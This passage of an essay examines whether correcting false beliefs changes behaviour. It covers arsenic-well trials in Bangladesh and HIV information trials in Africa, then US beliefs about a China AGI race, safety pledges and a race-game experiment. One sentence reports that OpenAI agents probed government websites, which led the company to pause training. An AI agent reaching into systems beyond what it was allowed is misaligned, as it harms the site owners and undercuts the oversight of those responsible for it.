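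Neidell and colleagues studied 21 large cities in Japan from 2007 to 2014. Households used less electricity within a month or two of a price rise, especially in winter, when most of the country relies on electric heating. Cold weather then killed more people than it had at lower prices. The researchers attribute at least 1,280 deaths in these cities to the higher prices between 2011 and 2014. The cities contained 28 percent of the population, and if the rest of the country responded the same way, the national total was more than 4,500. This excludes any deaths from the pollution that the extra fossil fuels produced.

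For comparison, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi cite a projection that radiation from the Fukushima accident will eventually kill about 130 people. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), an earlier version of their paper, concluded that the decision to stop nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident itself. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong. Closing the other reactors could only prevent further accidents, so the deaths from the shutdown should be compared with the deaths those accidents would have caused.

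The shutdown still looks hard to defend if we count only radiation deaths. Japan would have needed about 35 more accidents like Fukushima in four years to lose 4,500 people to radiation. But the figure of 130 excludes deaths from the evacuation. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture to the hardship that followed the disaster, many of them among elderly evacuees. If each new accident had killed that many people, two in four years would have been enough to match the 4,500 deaths. Even that seems very unlikely, given that Japan had run reactors for decades with only one disaster on this scale. A much worse accident near Tokyo is harder to rule out, and that risk could have outweighed the winter deaths even if its probability was low.

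It is therefore difficult to say whether the shutdown rested on a false belief, and Neidell and colleagues did not measure what officials or voters thought. Some people surely overestimated the danger of radiation. Others may have made a different mistake, treating the shutdown as removing a risk when it exchanged one risk for another. Neidell and colleagues mainly criticize this second mistake, which they think the precautionary principle encourages. The principle lets governments act against a possible danger before scientists have established how serious it is.

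Yet a well-informed person could have supported the shutdown, at least for a while. The accident had just shown that the country's regulators had misjudged an important risk, and nobody yet knew which other plants had similar weaknesses. Keeping reactors off during inspections was a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but this justification weakened the longer the shutdown lasted. Two reactors at the Ohi plant ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but the next restart, the first under new safety rules, was not until August 2015.

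The disagreement is also partly about values. A nuclear accident can empty whole towns for years, and people may reasonably want to avoid that even at the cost of more deaths spread across many winters. They may also care about nuclear waste or terrorism. If voters knew the likely number of winter deaths and still preferred to keep the reactors off, their decision would have caused harm without being based on a false belief. But few of them could have known the number, because prices rose gradually and a death in a cold flat is not recorded as a consequence of energy policy. The first version of the estimate appeared in 2019, after several reactors had restarted, so Japan's policy during the shutdown can't show whether knowing the number would have changed anyone's mind.

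## Experiments that correct people's beliefs

Researchers can test whether a mistaken belief about a danger affects people's behaviour by measuring what people believe, giving accurate information to a randomly chosen group, and later comparing that group's behaviour with everyone else's. Because the group is chosen at random, the two groups are alike on average in income, health and temperament. If the informed group behaves differently, the information is the most likely reason.

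The experiment measures the effect of being told something, which isn't quite the same as the effect of believing it. A health worker's visit might make people feel watched, or remind them of a danger they already knew about. Measuring beliefs again afterwards helps separate these explanations. Ethics also limit the design, because researchers can't leave a family uninformed for the sake of a comparison when they know the family is drinking poison.

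### Arsenic in Bangladesh

Until the 1970s most people in Bangladesh drank from ponds, which spread disease. Health campaigns then promoted tube wells, narrow pipes that draw up groundwater, and by 1990 more than 90 percent of the population relied on them. Nobody had realised that the groundwater contained natural arsenic, which can cause skin lesions, heart disease and cancer after years of exposure. A testing programme that began in 1998 found that 35 million people were drinking water with more arsenic than the national limit of 50 parts per billion, five times the World Health Organization's limit.

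Arsenic levels vary so much over short distances that a family with an unsafe well often lives near a safe one. Madajewicz, Pfaff and colleagues (2007), in *Can Information Alone Change Behavior?*, used this variation as a natural experiment. A household's characteristics did not predict how much arsenic its well contained, so bad test results were almost random. They estimate that knowing its well was unsafe made a household 37 percentage points more likely to change wells within a year. Households that changed wells increased the time they spent fetching water fifteenfold.

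The systematic review *Dissemination of Drinking Water Contamination Data to Consumers* (Lucas, Cabral and Colford, 2011) gives the simple percentages from part of the same research programme. After six to twelve months, 60 percent of people told that their well was unsafe had changed wells, compared with 14 percent of those told that theirs was safe and 8 percent in comparison areas outside the programme. The reviewers rated this comparison as having a high risk of bias because the groups differed from the start. The gap is still large, and the reasons people gave for changing wells are consistent with it. *Reduction in Urinary Arsenic Levels in Response to Arsenic Mitigation Efforts* (Chen, van Geen and colleagues, 2007) reports that 83 percent of people who left an unsafe well did so because it was unsafe, while most people who left a safe one did so for convenience.

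Other studies found smaller responses. Bennear, Tarozzi and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of a randomized controlled trial in arsenic risk communication*, visited 43 villages once to deliver test results. Pfaff, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2017) surveyed 4,109 households two years after the national testing campaign in their area. Ahmed and colleagues (2006) give a national figure. Barnwal, van Geen and colleagues (2017) sold tests to households in the Indian state of Bihar. By contrast, Opar, Pfaff and colleagues (2007) studied 6,500 households that had received health education as well as test results, in an area where the programme had also installed fifty deep community wells.

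| Study | What households received | Changed wells if told "unsafe" | Changed wells if told "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opar and colleagues | Tests, education, new community wells | 65% | 15% |
| Chen and colleagues | Tests, education, new community wells | 58% | 17% |
| Bennear and colleagues | Test result and one conversation | 35% | 7% |
| Barnwal and colleagues | Test that they paid for | About a third | Not reported here |
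| Ahmed and colleagues | National testing | About 29% | Not reported here |
| Pfaff and colleagues | National testing | 27% | Not reported here |

The two highest figures come from overlapping groups of people in the same small district, Araihazar, so they are closer to one result than two. Staff there reminded households about arsenic for years. Ahmed and colleagues credit education and repeated reminders with nearly doubling the response, but the new wells must also have made responding easier.

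Villagers already knew that arsenic was dangerous. Before giving anyone a test result, Bennear and colleagues asked people to imagine an adult who starts drinking from an unsafe well, and to put up to ten marbles in a cup to show how likely that adult was to become seriously ill. Villagers used 1.2 marbles on average for illness within a month or a year, but 7.8 for illness within ten or twenty years. They understood that arsenic works slowly, but they didn't know whether it was in their own water. Madajewicz and colleagues found that general warnings did not change behaviour unless households also had the result for their own well.

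Switching wells also reduced the harm. Chen and colleagues found that arsenic in urine fell by 46 percent among people who moved to a well known to be safe, though it remained higher than in people who had always used safe wells. An earlier study in the district, cited by Bennear and colleagues, estimated that drinking water with more than 150 parts per billion of arsenic almost doubles the death rate compared with drinking water below 10. So there is evidence both that a false or missing belief led these families to drink the water and that drinking it damaged their health.

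Some of the benefit was lost. In the survey by Pfaff and colleagues, 21 percent of the households that left an unsafe well had moved to one that nobody had tested. Some researchers suspect that shallow wells low in arsenic contain more germs, though the evidence is mixed. Balasubramanya, Pfaff and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of households' responses to the groundwater arsenic crisis in Bangladesh*, returned to the district in 2008 and found that 22 percent of households could not recall a test result from about five years earlier. Some of these households had stayed with an unsafe well or left a safe one. But most households that switched early had not gone back to their old wells, and many others had switched since. The share of households leaving unsafe wells had doubled since 2005, so a study that stopped after a year would have missed half the response.

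### Distance, neighbours and the wording of the message

Even in the most responsive villages, some families who knew their water was contaminated with arsenic went on drinking it. *A Cluster-Based Randomized Controlled Trial Promoting Community Participation in Arsenic Mitigation Efforts*, a trial of ways to deliver well tests, asked them why. Fifty-seven percent said the nearest safe well was too far away. The odds of switching to a safe well were about half as high for people who would have to walk more than five minutes as for those who lived closer. More than 70 percent of households switched in villages where fewer than 60 percent of wells were contaminated, but only 35 percent did in the worse-affected villages.

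Another 20 percent said they stayed because the well belonged to their family, and 11 percent said that neighbours with safe wells did not want to share. *Low-Cost Informational Intervention Reduced Drinking Water Arsenic Exposure in Bangladesh*, a later trial, cites a report by Madajewicz and colleagues that people share wells much more readily with relatives. The reluctant neighbours are a small example of an externality. An owner who turns a family away may know exactly what is in that family's water, but he would have to put up with a queue in his yard, while the risk of cancer falls on the family.

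Distance can't explain much of the inaction in the trial by Bennear and colleagues, because 94 percent of their households lived within 100 metres of a safe well. The trial tested how the message was worded. Every well got a metal plate showing its arsenic level and a picture of a hand holding a cup, crossed out if the level was above 50 parts per billion. In randomly chosen villages, staff only encouraged people to use a well labelled safe. In the others, they added that less arsenic is always better, so switching from a well at 200 parts per billion to one at 100 is worthwhile even though both are unsafe.

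The second message is more accurate, since the danger doesn't suddenly begin at 50, but it was no more effective at getting households to change wells and may have been less so. In villages that heard only the simple message, 29 percent of all households changed wells, compared with about 20 percent in villages that heard the fuller one. The difference could be due to chance, and it shrank to six or seven points after statistical adjustments, but the trial rules out the fuller message improving the rate by more than about two points.

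The average also seems to combine opposite reactions. Among households whose wells were slightly over the limit, at 50 to 100 parts per billion, 23 percent switched after the simple message and 35 percent after the fuller one. Among those above 100, 47 percent switched after the simple message and 29 percent after the fuller one. Of the possible explanations Bennear and colleagues offer, discouragement fits better, because people with very bad wells may decide that after so many years the damage must already be done. Another is that people with slightly unsafe wells conclude their water is almost safe, but those households switched more often after the fuller message. The researchers hadn't designed the trial to compare these groups, so they treat the pattern as something to test again. A trial in Malawi tested directly for the same kind of reasoning.

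### Older partners in Kenya

The official HIV curriculum in Kenyan schools taught teenagers to abstain from sex until marriage. *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (Dupas, 2011) reports a randomised trial that compared this curriculum with a narrower message. Researchers told pupils in some schools how the risk of HIV infection varied with a partner's age. Older men are more likely than teenage boys to carry the virus, so a girl who goes out with an adult takes a greater risk than one who goes out with a classmate.

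Teenagers may not report their sex lives truthfully, so Dupas used pregnancy as a more objective sign of unprotected sex. The information about partners' ages cut teenage pregnancy by 28 percent, while the abstinence curriculum had no effect. According to a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, the rate of childbearing with men at least five years older fell by 61 percent, and childbearing with adolescent partners did not rise to offset this. The girls' own reports suggest that they replaced older partners with boys their own age.

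This is strong evidence that information can change risky behaviour, but the message was about HIV, not pregnancy. J-PAL puts the cost of preventing one pregnancy at $98, while its estimates for preventing one HIV infection range from just under $400 to almost $2,000. The HIV estimates vary because researchers had to assume how many infections go with each pregnancy by an older man.

Abstinence means giving up sex, while the information about age let a girl reduce her risk by choosing a different partner. The comparison therefore doesn't show that facts generally work better than moral advice. A curriculum of accurate statistics that ended in a call for abstinence might also have failed, because teenagers who were willing to change partners may have been unwilling to go without one.

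### Fatalism in Malawi

The Kenyan trial taught girls that some partners were more dangerous than others. Kerwin (2022), in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?*, studied people in Malawi who greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. He told a randomly chosen group the true average risk, which is low. As expected, this group had more sex on average, but only slightly, and those who had been most frightened had sharply less.

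Kerwin explains this by fatalism, by which he means that a greater perceived risk can lead someone to take more risks. Suppose a man has had sex ten times with an infected partner and thinks each act has a probability x of infecting him. He then believes the chance that he is still uninfected is (1 − x)^10. The next act can infect him only if he is still uninfected, so it adds a risk of x(1 − x)^10. This added risk rises until x reaches about 9 percent, then falls because he becomes increasingly sure that he already has the virus.

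Now suppose that the true risk is 0.1 percent per act, and that a health worker persuades two such men of it.

| Believed risk per act | Believed chance that he is already infected | Believed added risk of the next act | Added risk after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.05% | 0.1% |

Both men learn that sex is much less dangerous than they had thought. The moderately mistaken man now has less reason to be careful. The other man has twice as much reason to be careful as before, because he has learned that he probably still has his health to protect. Each man reasons correctly from what he believes, and Good's theorem implies that both should welcome the information.

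In a 2018 version of the study, Kerwin reported that for each 1 percent increase in perceived risk, sexual risk-taking fell by 2.3 percent among people with the lowest initial beliefs about the risk and rose by 2.9 percent among those with the highest. Fatalistic responses were also stronger in people who thought they might already have HIV, as they should be if the explanation is right. On a World Bank blog, Kerwin suggests that these opposite responses may explain why Africans had seemed to react so little to the epidemic, since they largely cancel out in the average. More than one Malawian in ten had HIV, but couples used condoms in only 12 percent of sex acts.

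For the moderately frightened majority, exaggerated fear was a protective error of the kind the threshold model describes, at least for HIV, and correcting it made them a little less careful. Whether the correction did more good than harm depends on whose behavior changed. Sexual activity fell most sharply among fatalists who had been having the most sex. They may also have been the most likely to catch or pass on the virus, so infections could have fallen even as total sexual activity rose. A change in sexual activity alone can't establish that infections fell.

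Fatalism also affects other people. A man who is sure that he has HIV sees no benefit to himself in using a condom, but using one could protect his next partner. The model includes only his own risk. If he also cares about his partners, falsely believing he has HIV could make him more careful, and correcting that belief could make him less careful.

In a second Malawian trial, Ciancio, Delavande and colleagues (2020) gave people aged 45 and over accurate information about their chances of survival, which many had underestimated. A year later, they were having less risky sex and investing more in their farms. The researchers found that a main reason for the change in sexual behaviour was what people had learned about others' survival. If people with HIV also live longer than expected, more potential partners are infected at any one time, and casual sex is more dangerous.

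### Corrected beliefs without better choices

Information changed somebody's behavior in all these trials, but it can also correct a belief without changing the decision, or even make the decision worse. Nyhan and Reifler's *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (2015) reports a nationally representative survey in which 43 percent of Americans thought the flu vaccine could give people flu. Some participants saw a correction adapted from official health advice. The correction reduced belief in the myth, but it also made those most worried about side effects less likely to intend to get vaccinated.

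One interpretation is that the myth had never been the worried participants' main reason for refusing. They may have disliked vaccination in general and cited the myth because it was a respectable objection. Once the correction removed that objection, they could turn to others, perhaps more forcefully because they had lost one. This is close to Mercier and Altay's view that people often adopt beliefs to justify what they already want to do.

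The drop in intentions is much less certain than the change in belief. It appeared in only one group of participants, and Kathryn Haglin, a political scientist, found no drop when she repeated the experiment in 2017. Survey intentions are also a poor substitute for vaccination records. The safest conclusion is that removing this myth didn't make people in general more willing to be vaccinated. Dartmouth's *Study* (2014) quotes Nyhan as saying that direct correction "may not be the most effective approach".

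Correcting beliefs also does little for people who were never too optimistic. In Cambodia, researchers showed households evidence that their water was contaminated. *Seeing, Believing, and Behaving* reports that poorer households that had thought the water fairly safe became more worried, and their demand for a water treatment product rose. Better-off households had already been more pessimistic, and their demand did not change significantly. An average across both groups would understate the effect of information on people who had been mistaken and overstate it for everyone else.

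In a trial in Kenya, Luoto and Levine gave families free products for treating water, so price was no obstacle. Telling families about contamination in local water raised the share who treated it by 7 to 10 percentage points. Persuasive messages based on psychological research added another 9 to 11. The persuasive messages therefore had at least as large an effect as the information, which suggests that many families already knew enough to act but hadn't done so. This result needs some caution, since Lucas and colleagues found only statistically insignificant increases in water treatment in the two studies of faecal contamination they reviewed, one of which was also Kenyan.

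### Pooled estimates

Estimating the usual effect of a changed belief takes more than one trial. In 2014 the psychologists Paschal Sheeran, Peter Harris and Tracy Epton published a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments that had made people feel more at risk. On average, the experiments raised people's intentions to protect themselves by 0.31 standard deviations and their protective behaviour by 0.23. An increase of 0.23 would move a person from the middle of the uninformed group to about its 59th percentile.

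The effect on behaviour roughly doubled, to 0.45, in experiments that also convinced people that a precaution would work and that they could manage it. This fits the arsenic studies, where a warning was most useful to a family with a safe well nearby. But the meta-analysis measures the effect of making people more alarmed, whether or not that made their beliefs more accurate, and it leaves out corrections like Kerwin's that reduce perceived risk.

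In a broader and more discouraging review published in 2024, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues compared meta-analyses of many ways to change behaviour and ranked them by average effect. Among methods aimed at individuals, increasing knowledge had the smallest effect, changing beliefs had a somewhat larger one, and changing habits had the largest. Among methods that alter people's surroundings, making the desired behaviour easier had the largest effect. They advised governments to remove obstacles instead of concentrating on what people know.

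These averages seem inconsistent with the villages where more than half the families changed wells after a test, but most information campaigns tell people something they have heard before, such as that smoking is harmful. Bangladeshi families with unsafe wells had safe ones nearby but could not tell which they were. The tests gave each household a new fact about its own water, and the labels on other wells showed it where to go instead. When ignorance is the obstacle, as it was here, correcting it makes the better behaviour easier.

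### When correction worked

Correcting people's beliefs did the most good where they could easily act on the new information. The evidence for this is fairly strong because several kinds of study support it. In Bangladesh, people were less likely to switch to a safe well if it was even a five-minute walk away. In Kenya, the girls who received information could act on it by choosing another partner. The meta-analysis found larger effects when people thought they could carry out a precaution. None of this evidence is quite conclusive. In Bangladesh, for example, the distance to a safe well was not varied experimentally, and villages with distant safe wells tend to have more arsenic overall, so distance may not explain the whole difference.

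The message also had to bear on a particular choice, and people acted most readily on a fact that settled which of two things to do. Test results for individual wells changed behavior where general warnings about arsenic had failed to, as did information about the relative danger of older men where a general curriculum had failed. Precision was less useful, since the fuller arsenic message was more accurate but no more effective.

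Nearly everyone in these trials stood to suffer from their own mistake. Families that drank from unsafe wells risked their own health, as did girls with older partners. The threshold model implies that this condition matters most, because an accurate belief restrains people only to the extent that they would bear the loss themselves. The trials can't confirm this because none of them varied who would be hurt. Reports of well owners refusing to share hint that it is true, but they come only from neighbours' complaints.

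This is the main reason to doubt that the results apply to companies and governments. Exxon's managers had specific and accurate forecasts of a harm that would fall almost entirely on others, and the company went on selling oil. If a trial told managers about a danger to their own staff or profits, they might respond more as households do, but that would be little evidence of how they would treat dangers to strangers.

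In a household, the person who hears the warning usually also decides what to do. Bennear and colleagues tried to interview the woman who chose where the family got its water. An organisation may have no such person. Turner's inquiries found facts scattered among people who never compared them. A researcher could therefore correct an engineer's belief without affecting the decision, or a director's belief without changing what subordinates do. Competition is another difference. A family that walks to a cleaner well loses only time, but a company can lose a contract to a rival by being careful.

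A partly effective warning also prevents less harm where the unilateralist's curse applies, because any one actor can cause the harm alone. A warning that persuades six families in ten to leave a poisoned well protects about six in ten. But if a warning has a 60 percent chance of stopping each of five independent laboratories from releasing something dangerous, there is still a 92 percent chance that at least one will do so.

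Organisations can employ people to interpret complicated evidence, so they might avoid the trouble that villagers apparently had with a graded scale of arsenic levels. They also keep records, which should make them less likely to forget a test result, and they can often afford to create an alternative, while a poor family has to find one. A well-informed company that wanted to prevent harm could therefore respond better than most households.

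## AI developers' beliefs about their rivals

A company that fears losing to a competitor decides how careful to be partly by guessing what the competitor is doing. In the United States, the most influential belief about AI competition is that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, and that the United States must get there first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who considers Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. It also quotes the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the idea of a race to an irreversible lead a "dangerous fiction". Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a summary in Russian, reports that Foreign Policy has compared the belief to the missile gap.

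The belief combines four claims that could be true or false separately: that the Chinese government is trying to build AGI as fast as it can, that Chinese companies are too, that they have the money and chips to succeed, and that whoever builds AGI first will gain a decisive advantage.

### What Beijing is planning

In August 2025 the Chinese government published its AI+ Initiative, a plan to spread AI through industry and public services. It aims for 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, although Minval Politika notes that it is unclear what these percentages measure. According to Transformer, the plan never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) similarly describes Chinese officials as preoccupied with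 domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer.

People who think Beijing is racing to build AGI have often cited a 2023 meeting at which the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can mean AGI or AI with many uses. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged an imaginary debate between a believer in the Chinese sprint and a sceptic, and judged that the sceptic had the better case. About two months after the Politburo meeting, a party newspaper had explained the phrase as AI that can do several kinds of task. The industry ministry then offered funding for "AGI" projects, but it listed AGI beside the metaverse and asked for data centres with only 1,024 chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

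China's five-year plan of March 2026 encourages researchers to "explore pathways" toward AGI. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that the plan's term for AGI can no longer safely be read as general-purpose AI, because the plan mentions general-purpose models separately. She also reports that a professor who works on AGI briefed the Politburo in April 2025 at a meeting chaired by President Xi Jinping. But the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian describes Beijing as curious about AGI rather than convinced that it is coming.

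The guidelines China's leadership issued in October 2026 fit this description. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reports that they promote wider use of AI and technological self-reliance, and call for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI controllable. They also discourage speculative or duplicated investment, which a government in a hurry might have tolerated. In November the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that one China specialist considers this the strongest such language in a Chinese outlet of that authority. The *Qiushi* article shows that people close to the leadership take very powerful AI seriously, but it did not call for slowing down, and some readers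 think it expressed only the journal's own view.

China could be running a secret programme that its published plans don't mention, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. But to build AGI quickly, it would probably have to gather a large share of the country's best chips in a few places. ChinaTalk reported that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but scattered them among many small clusters, and Transformer found no later effort to centralise them. The claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI is therefore probably false, though the evidence against it was stronger in early 2025 than it is now.

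### What Chinese companies are building

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called AGI his company's destination, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has called it his company's ultimate goal. In March 2026, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treated these two as exceptions in a Chinese AI industry that competes mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and robots. Qian thinks there are many more exceptions, including the leaders of the start-ups Z.ai (also called Zhipu) and MiniMax.

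AI developers don't all mean the same thing by AGI. Many prominent Chinese scientists think an AI can reach human-level intelligence only by acting in the physical world and learning from the results, which would require robots and a great deal of time. American laboratories expect to reach AGI faster by having AI write the software for its own successors. If Chinese laboratories followed only the first approach, they would not be competing in the race that Americans have in mind.

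But several are also following the second. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute claimed that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither organisation described this as recursive self-improvement, the usual American term for AI that improves itself without human help. Qian concludes that analysts who search Chinese documents for American terms will overlook relevant work. This weakens any argument based on what the AI+ Initiative omits, at least when the argument is about companies.

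Chinese developers have since begun to use the American term "recursive self-improvement". Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, called it a critical path to AGI and warned that it could create new risks for human oversight. According to jacquesthibs, Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

These statements also serve as advertising. Z.ai's chief executive, for example, described his path to AGI shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The published results are more modest than the claims. UA.News' *Chinese researchers propose five levels of AI self-improvement* describes a system that slightly raised a mid-sized language model's test scores over four rounds of training. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, objected that programs which improve through feedback have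 existed for decades, and that doing original research and testing it in the real world is much harder. Some Chinese companies are clearly trying to build AGI, but it's harder to tell how far they have got.

### Money, chips and a lag of months

American companies are spending far more than Chinese ones. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, cites a Goldman Sachs projection that five large American companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for four Chinese companies. The Chinese figure may be too low, because ByteDance and Tencent alone could come close to it in a year. OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국* reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was raising its investment to as much as $70 billion, and that Tencent invested 52.8 billion yuan (more than $7 billion) in a single quarter.

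Belfield defined a sprint by comparison with the Manhattan Project, which peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP. China's economy produces roughly $20 trillion a year, so $102 billion would be about 0.5 percent. By that measure, Chinese companies are sprinting, and American companies several times as hard. But the comparison exaggerates the effort on both sides, because much of the money pays for data centres that run chatbots and ordinary cloud services.

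Minval Politika reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the best American ones, despite the difference in spending. Heffernan cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that may explain why. America's roughly sixteenfold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about thirteen months, but Chinese laboratories cut this to about six and a half months through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Brookings considers distillation only part of the explanation, since Chinese laboratories have also published real innovations.

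If the United States stopped developing AI for a year, a Chinese company six months behind might overtake it by continuing at its usual pace, whatever the Chinese government thought about AGI. This makes the case for hurrying more reasonable than the evidence about Chinese policy suggests. But a company that depends on distilling the leader's models might not keep up its usual pace, because it would have less to copy if the leader stopped releasing better ones.

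Many Americans also overestimate some of China's advantages. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian examines several. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips. Some well-known Chinese researchers have returned to China, but of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. She thinks people mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for usable capabilities. A similar error led Americans to believe in a missile gap with the Soviet Union.

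### Whether coming first would be decisive

The belief that the first country to build AGI would stay ahead rests largely on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. Chow (2026) explains in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s for a process in which a machine improves itself, gets better at doing so, and soon far surpasses human intelligence. If this happened, a six-month lead might grow until no rival could close it.

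Nobody can check this claim against a past case. It requires that progress speed up faster than knowledge of it spreads, and experience with distillation suggests that some knowledge spreads quickly. It also requires that chips, experiments and factories don't slow the machine down. Even if both conditions held, the winner would gain only if it could control what it had built, which would be less likely if it had cut corners to win.

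American officials have also disagreed about the goal of the AI race with China. Transformer reports that members of the Biden administration worried that the first country to reach AGI would dominate permanently, and that they restricted China's access to advanced chips partly for this reason. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, and his colleague David Sacks said that winning meant having the world run on American technology. Both still described the competition with China as a race.

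This resembles the shift in American fears from a bomber gap to a missile gap. It suggests that American enthusiasm for racing China doesn't depend on any particular belief about AGI. It is weaker evidence than a correction test because the people in charge had changed and nobody had learned that they were wrong.

### Belief or sales pitch

In 2017 Sam Altman, one of OpenAI's founders, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. Transformer adds that one official later concluded the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". China did announce a plan that year to become a world leader in AI by 2030. But the resulting research programme spent only about $300 million on dozens of small projects, according to the sceptic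 in ChinaTalk's debate, and the government was then more interested in uses such as facial recognition.

The claim was therefore almost certainly false. It was insincere only if Altman knew this, and the official's conclusion doesn't establish that he did. He could have misread the Chinese plan, as others in Washington did.

Other companies have also used the race with China to argue for policies they wanted. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen's investment firm campaigned against SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests for powerful AI models, saying the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than thirty times in its proposals for Trump's AI plan, including to support its request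 for looser copyright rules for training data. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you could "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Companies have also used the same race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China so that the United States stays ahead. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says the United States wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies may be sincere, but each has reached the conclusion that suits its business, as Mercier and Altay would expect.

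Sacrifices made for a stated belief would be better evidence of sincerity, but they are hard to find. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the free world's survival depended on beating China to AGI. He then started an investment fund that bought shares in energy, chip and data centre companies. These investments were a real bet on AI, but they could pay off whether or not China was racing.

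Transformer discloses that the writer of its article co-authored Ó hÉigeartaigh's paper, and that its main funder also supported two of the research organisations that influenced the Biden administration's chip policy. The writer concedes that some people who warn about China sincerely believe what they say. Even an insincere warning could do harm if it persuaded legislators to reject a good safety law.

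### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it rewrote its safety policy and dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would not pause development without a significant lead over a competitor.

A company with this rule might continue a dangerous project because it wrongly thinks a rival is close. But false beliefs about China can explain only part of the change, because the condition as reported applies to any competitor, and some of Anthropic's closest competitors are American companies openly trying to build AGI. Even if Anthropic learned that every Chinese laboratory was years behind, it would still lack a significant lead over its American rivals, so it could go ahead.

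The belief about China matters more when all the American companies consider slowing down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed such a slowdown in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He added that the companies could slow down only as much as the American lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allowed, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. A pause would therefore depend on estimates of the size of that lead and how quickly China would close it.

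Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She points out that evaluations had put Chinese models behind American ones throughout the previous year, yet people kept saying that China was catching up or winning. If these measurements didn't reassure anyone, a more accurate one may not either. But her evidence doesn't show that the worry is only an excuse, because someone who thinks making AI safe would take two years could know that the lead is six months and reasonably want a larger one.

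Competition hasn't prevented every pause. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had stopped some training that month after its agents probed government websites. But OpenAI was responding to incidents involving its own models, and stopping didn't require it to trust a rival.

### How a race belief can make itself true

A developer's false belief that a rival is racing could become true, because the rival can see the developer's preparations and respond by racing. We can work out how this could happen from the rules of a recent experiment. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played companies that were developing a technology.

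In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step, and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned 1.4 points more in that round, whatever the other player did. A race lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, and players who tied won 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum.

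Suppose the maximum is 60 percent and each player must choose one policy for the whole race. Two Safe players each earn 9 points from the rounds and 50 from the tie. A player who chooses Unsafe against a Safe rival earns 121.6 before any setback but has only a 40 percent chance of keeping it. The rules then give these average results:

| Your policy | If the rival is always Safe | If the rival is always Unsafe |
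|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

A company does best by matching the policy it expects from its rival, and Unsafe becomes the better choice when the chance of an Unsafe rival exceeds about 32 percent. Suppose both companies intend to be Safe, but one wrongly comes to believe there is a 50 percent chance its rival will be Unsafe. It should then switch to Unsafe. If the rival learns of this in time, it should switch too, which makes the first company's fear come true and lowers each company's expected score from 59 points to 27.2.

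Correcting the belief would have helped only before the rival responded. An investigator arriving later would find two companies with accurate beliefs about each other and might conclude that no false belief had been involved. The effect of a false belief also depends on the payoffs. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, being Unsafe is always better, so beliefs about the rival make no difference. Players who can change course every round can also copy each other's last move. In an analysis that allows this, Fernández Domingos and Han find that cautious play is stable at a maximum risk of 90 percent but not at 60 percent.

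### What the players did

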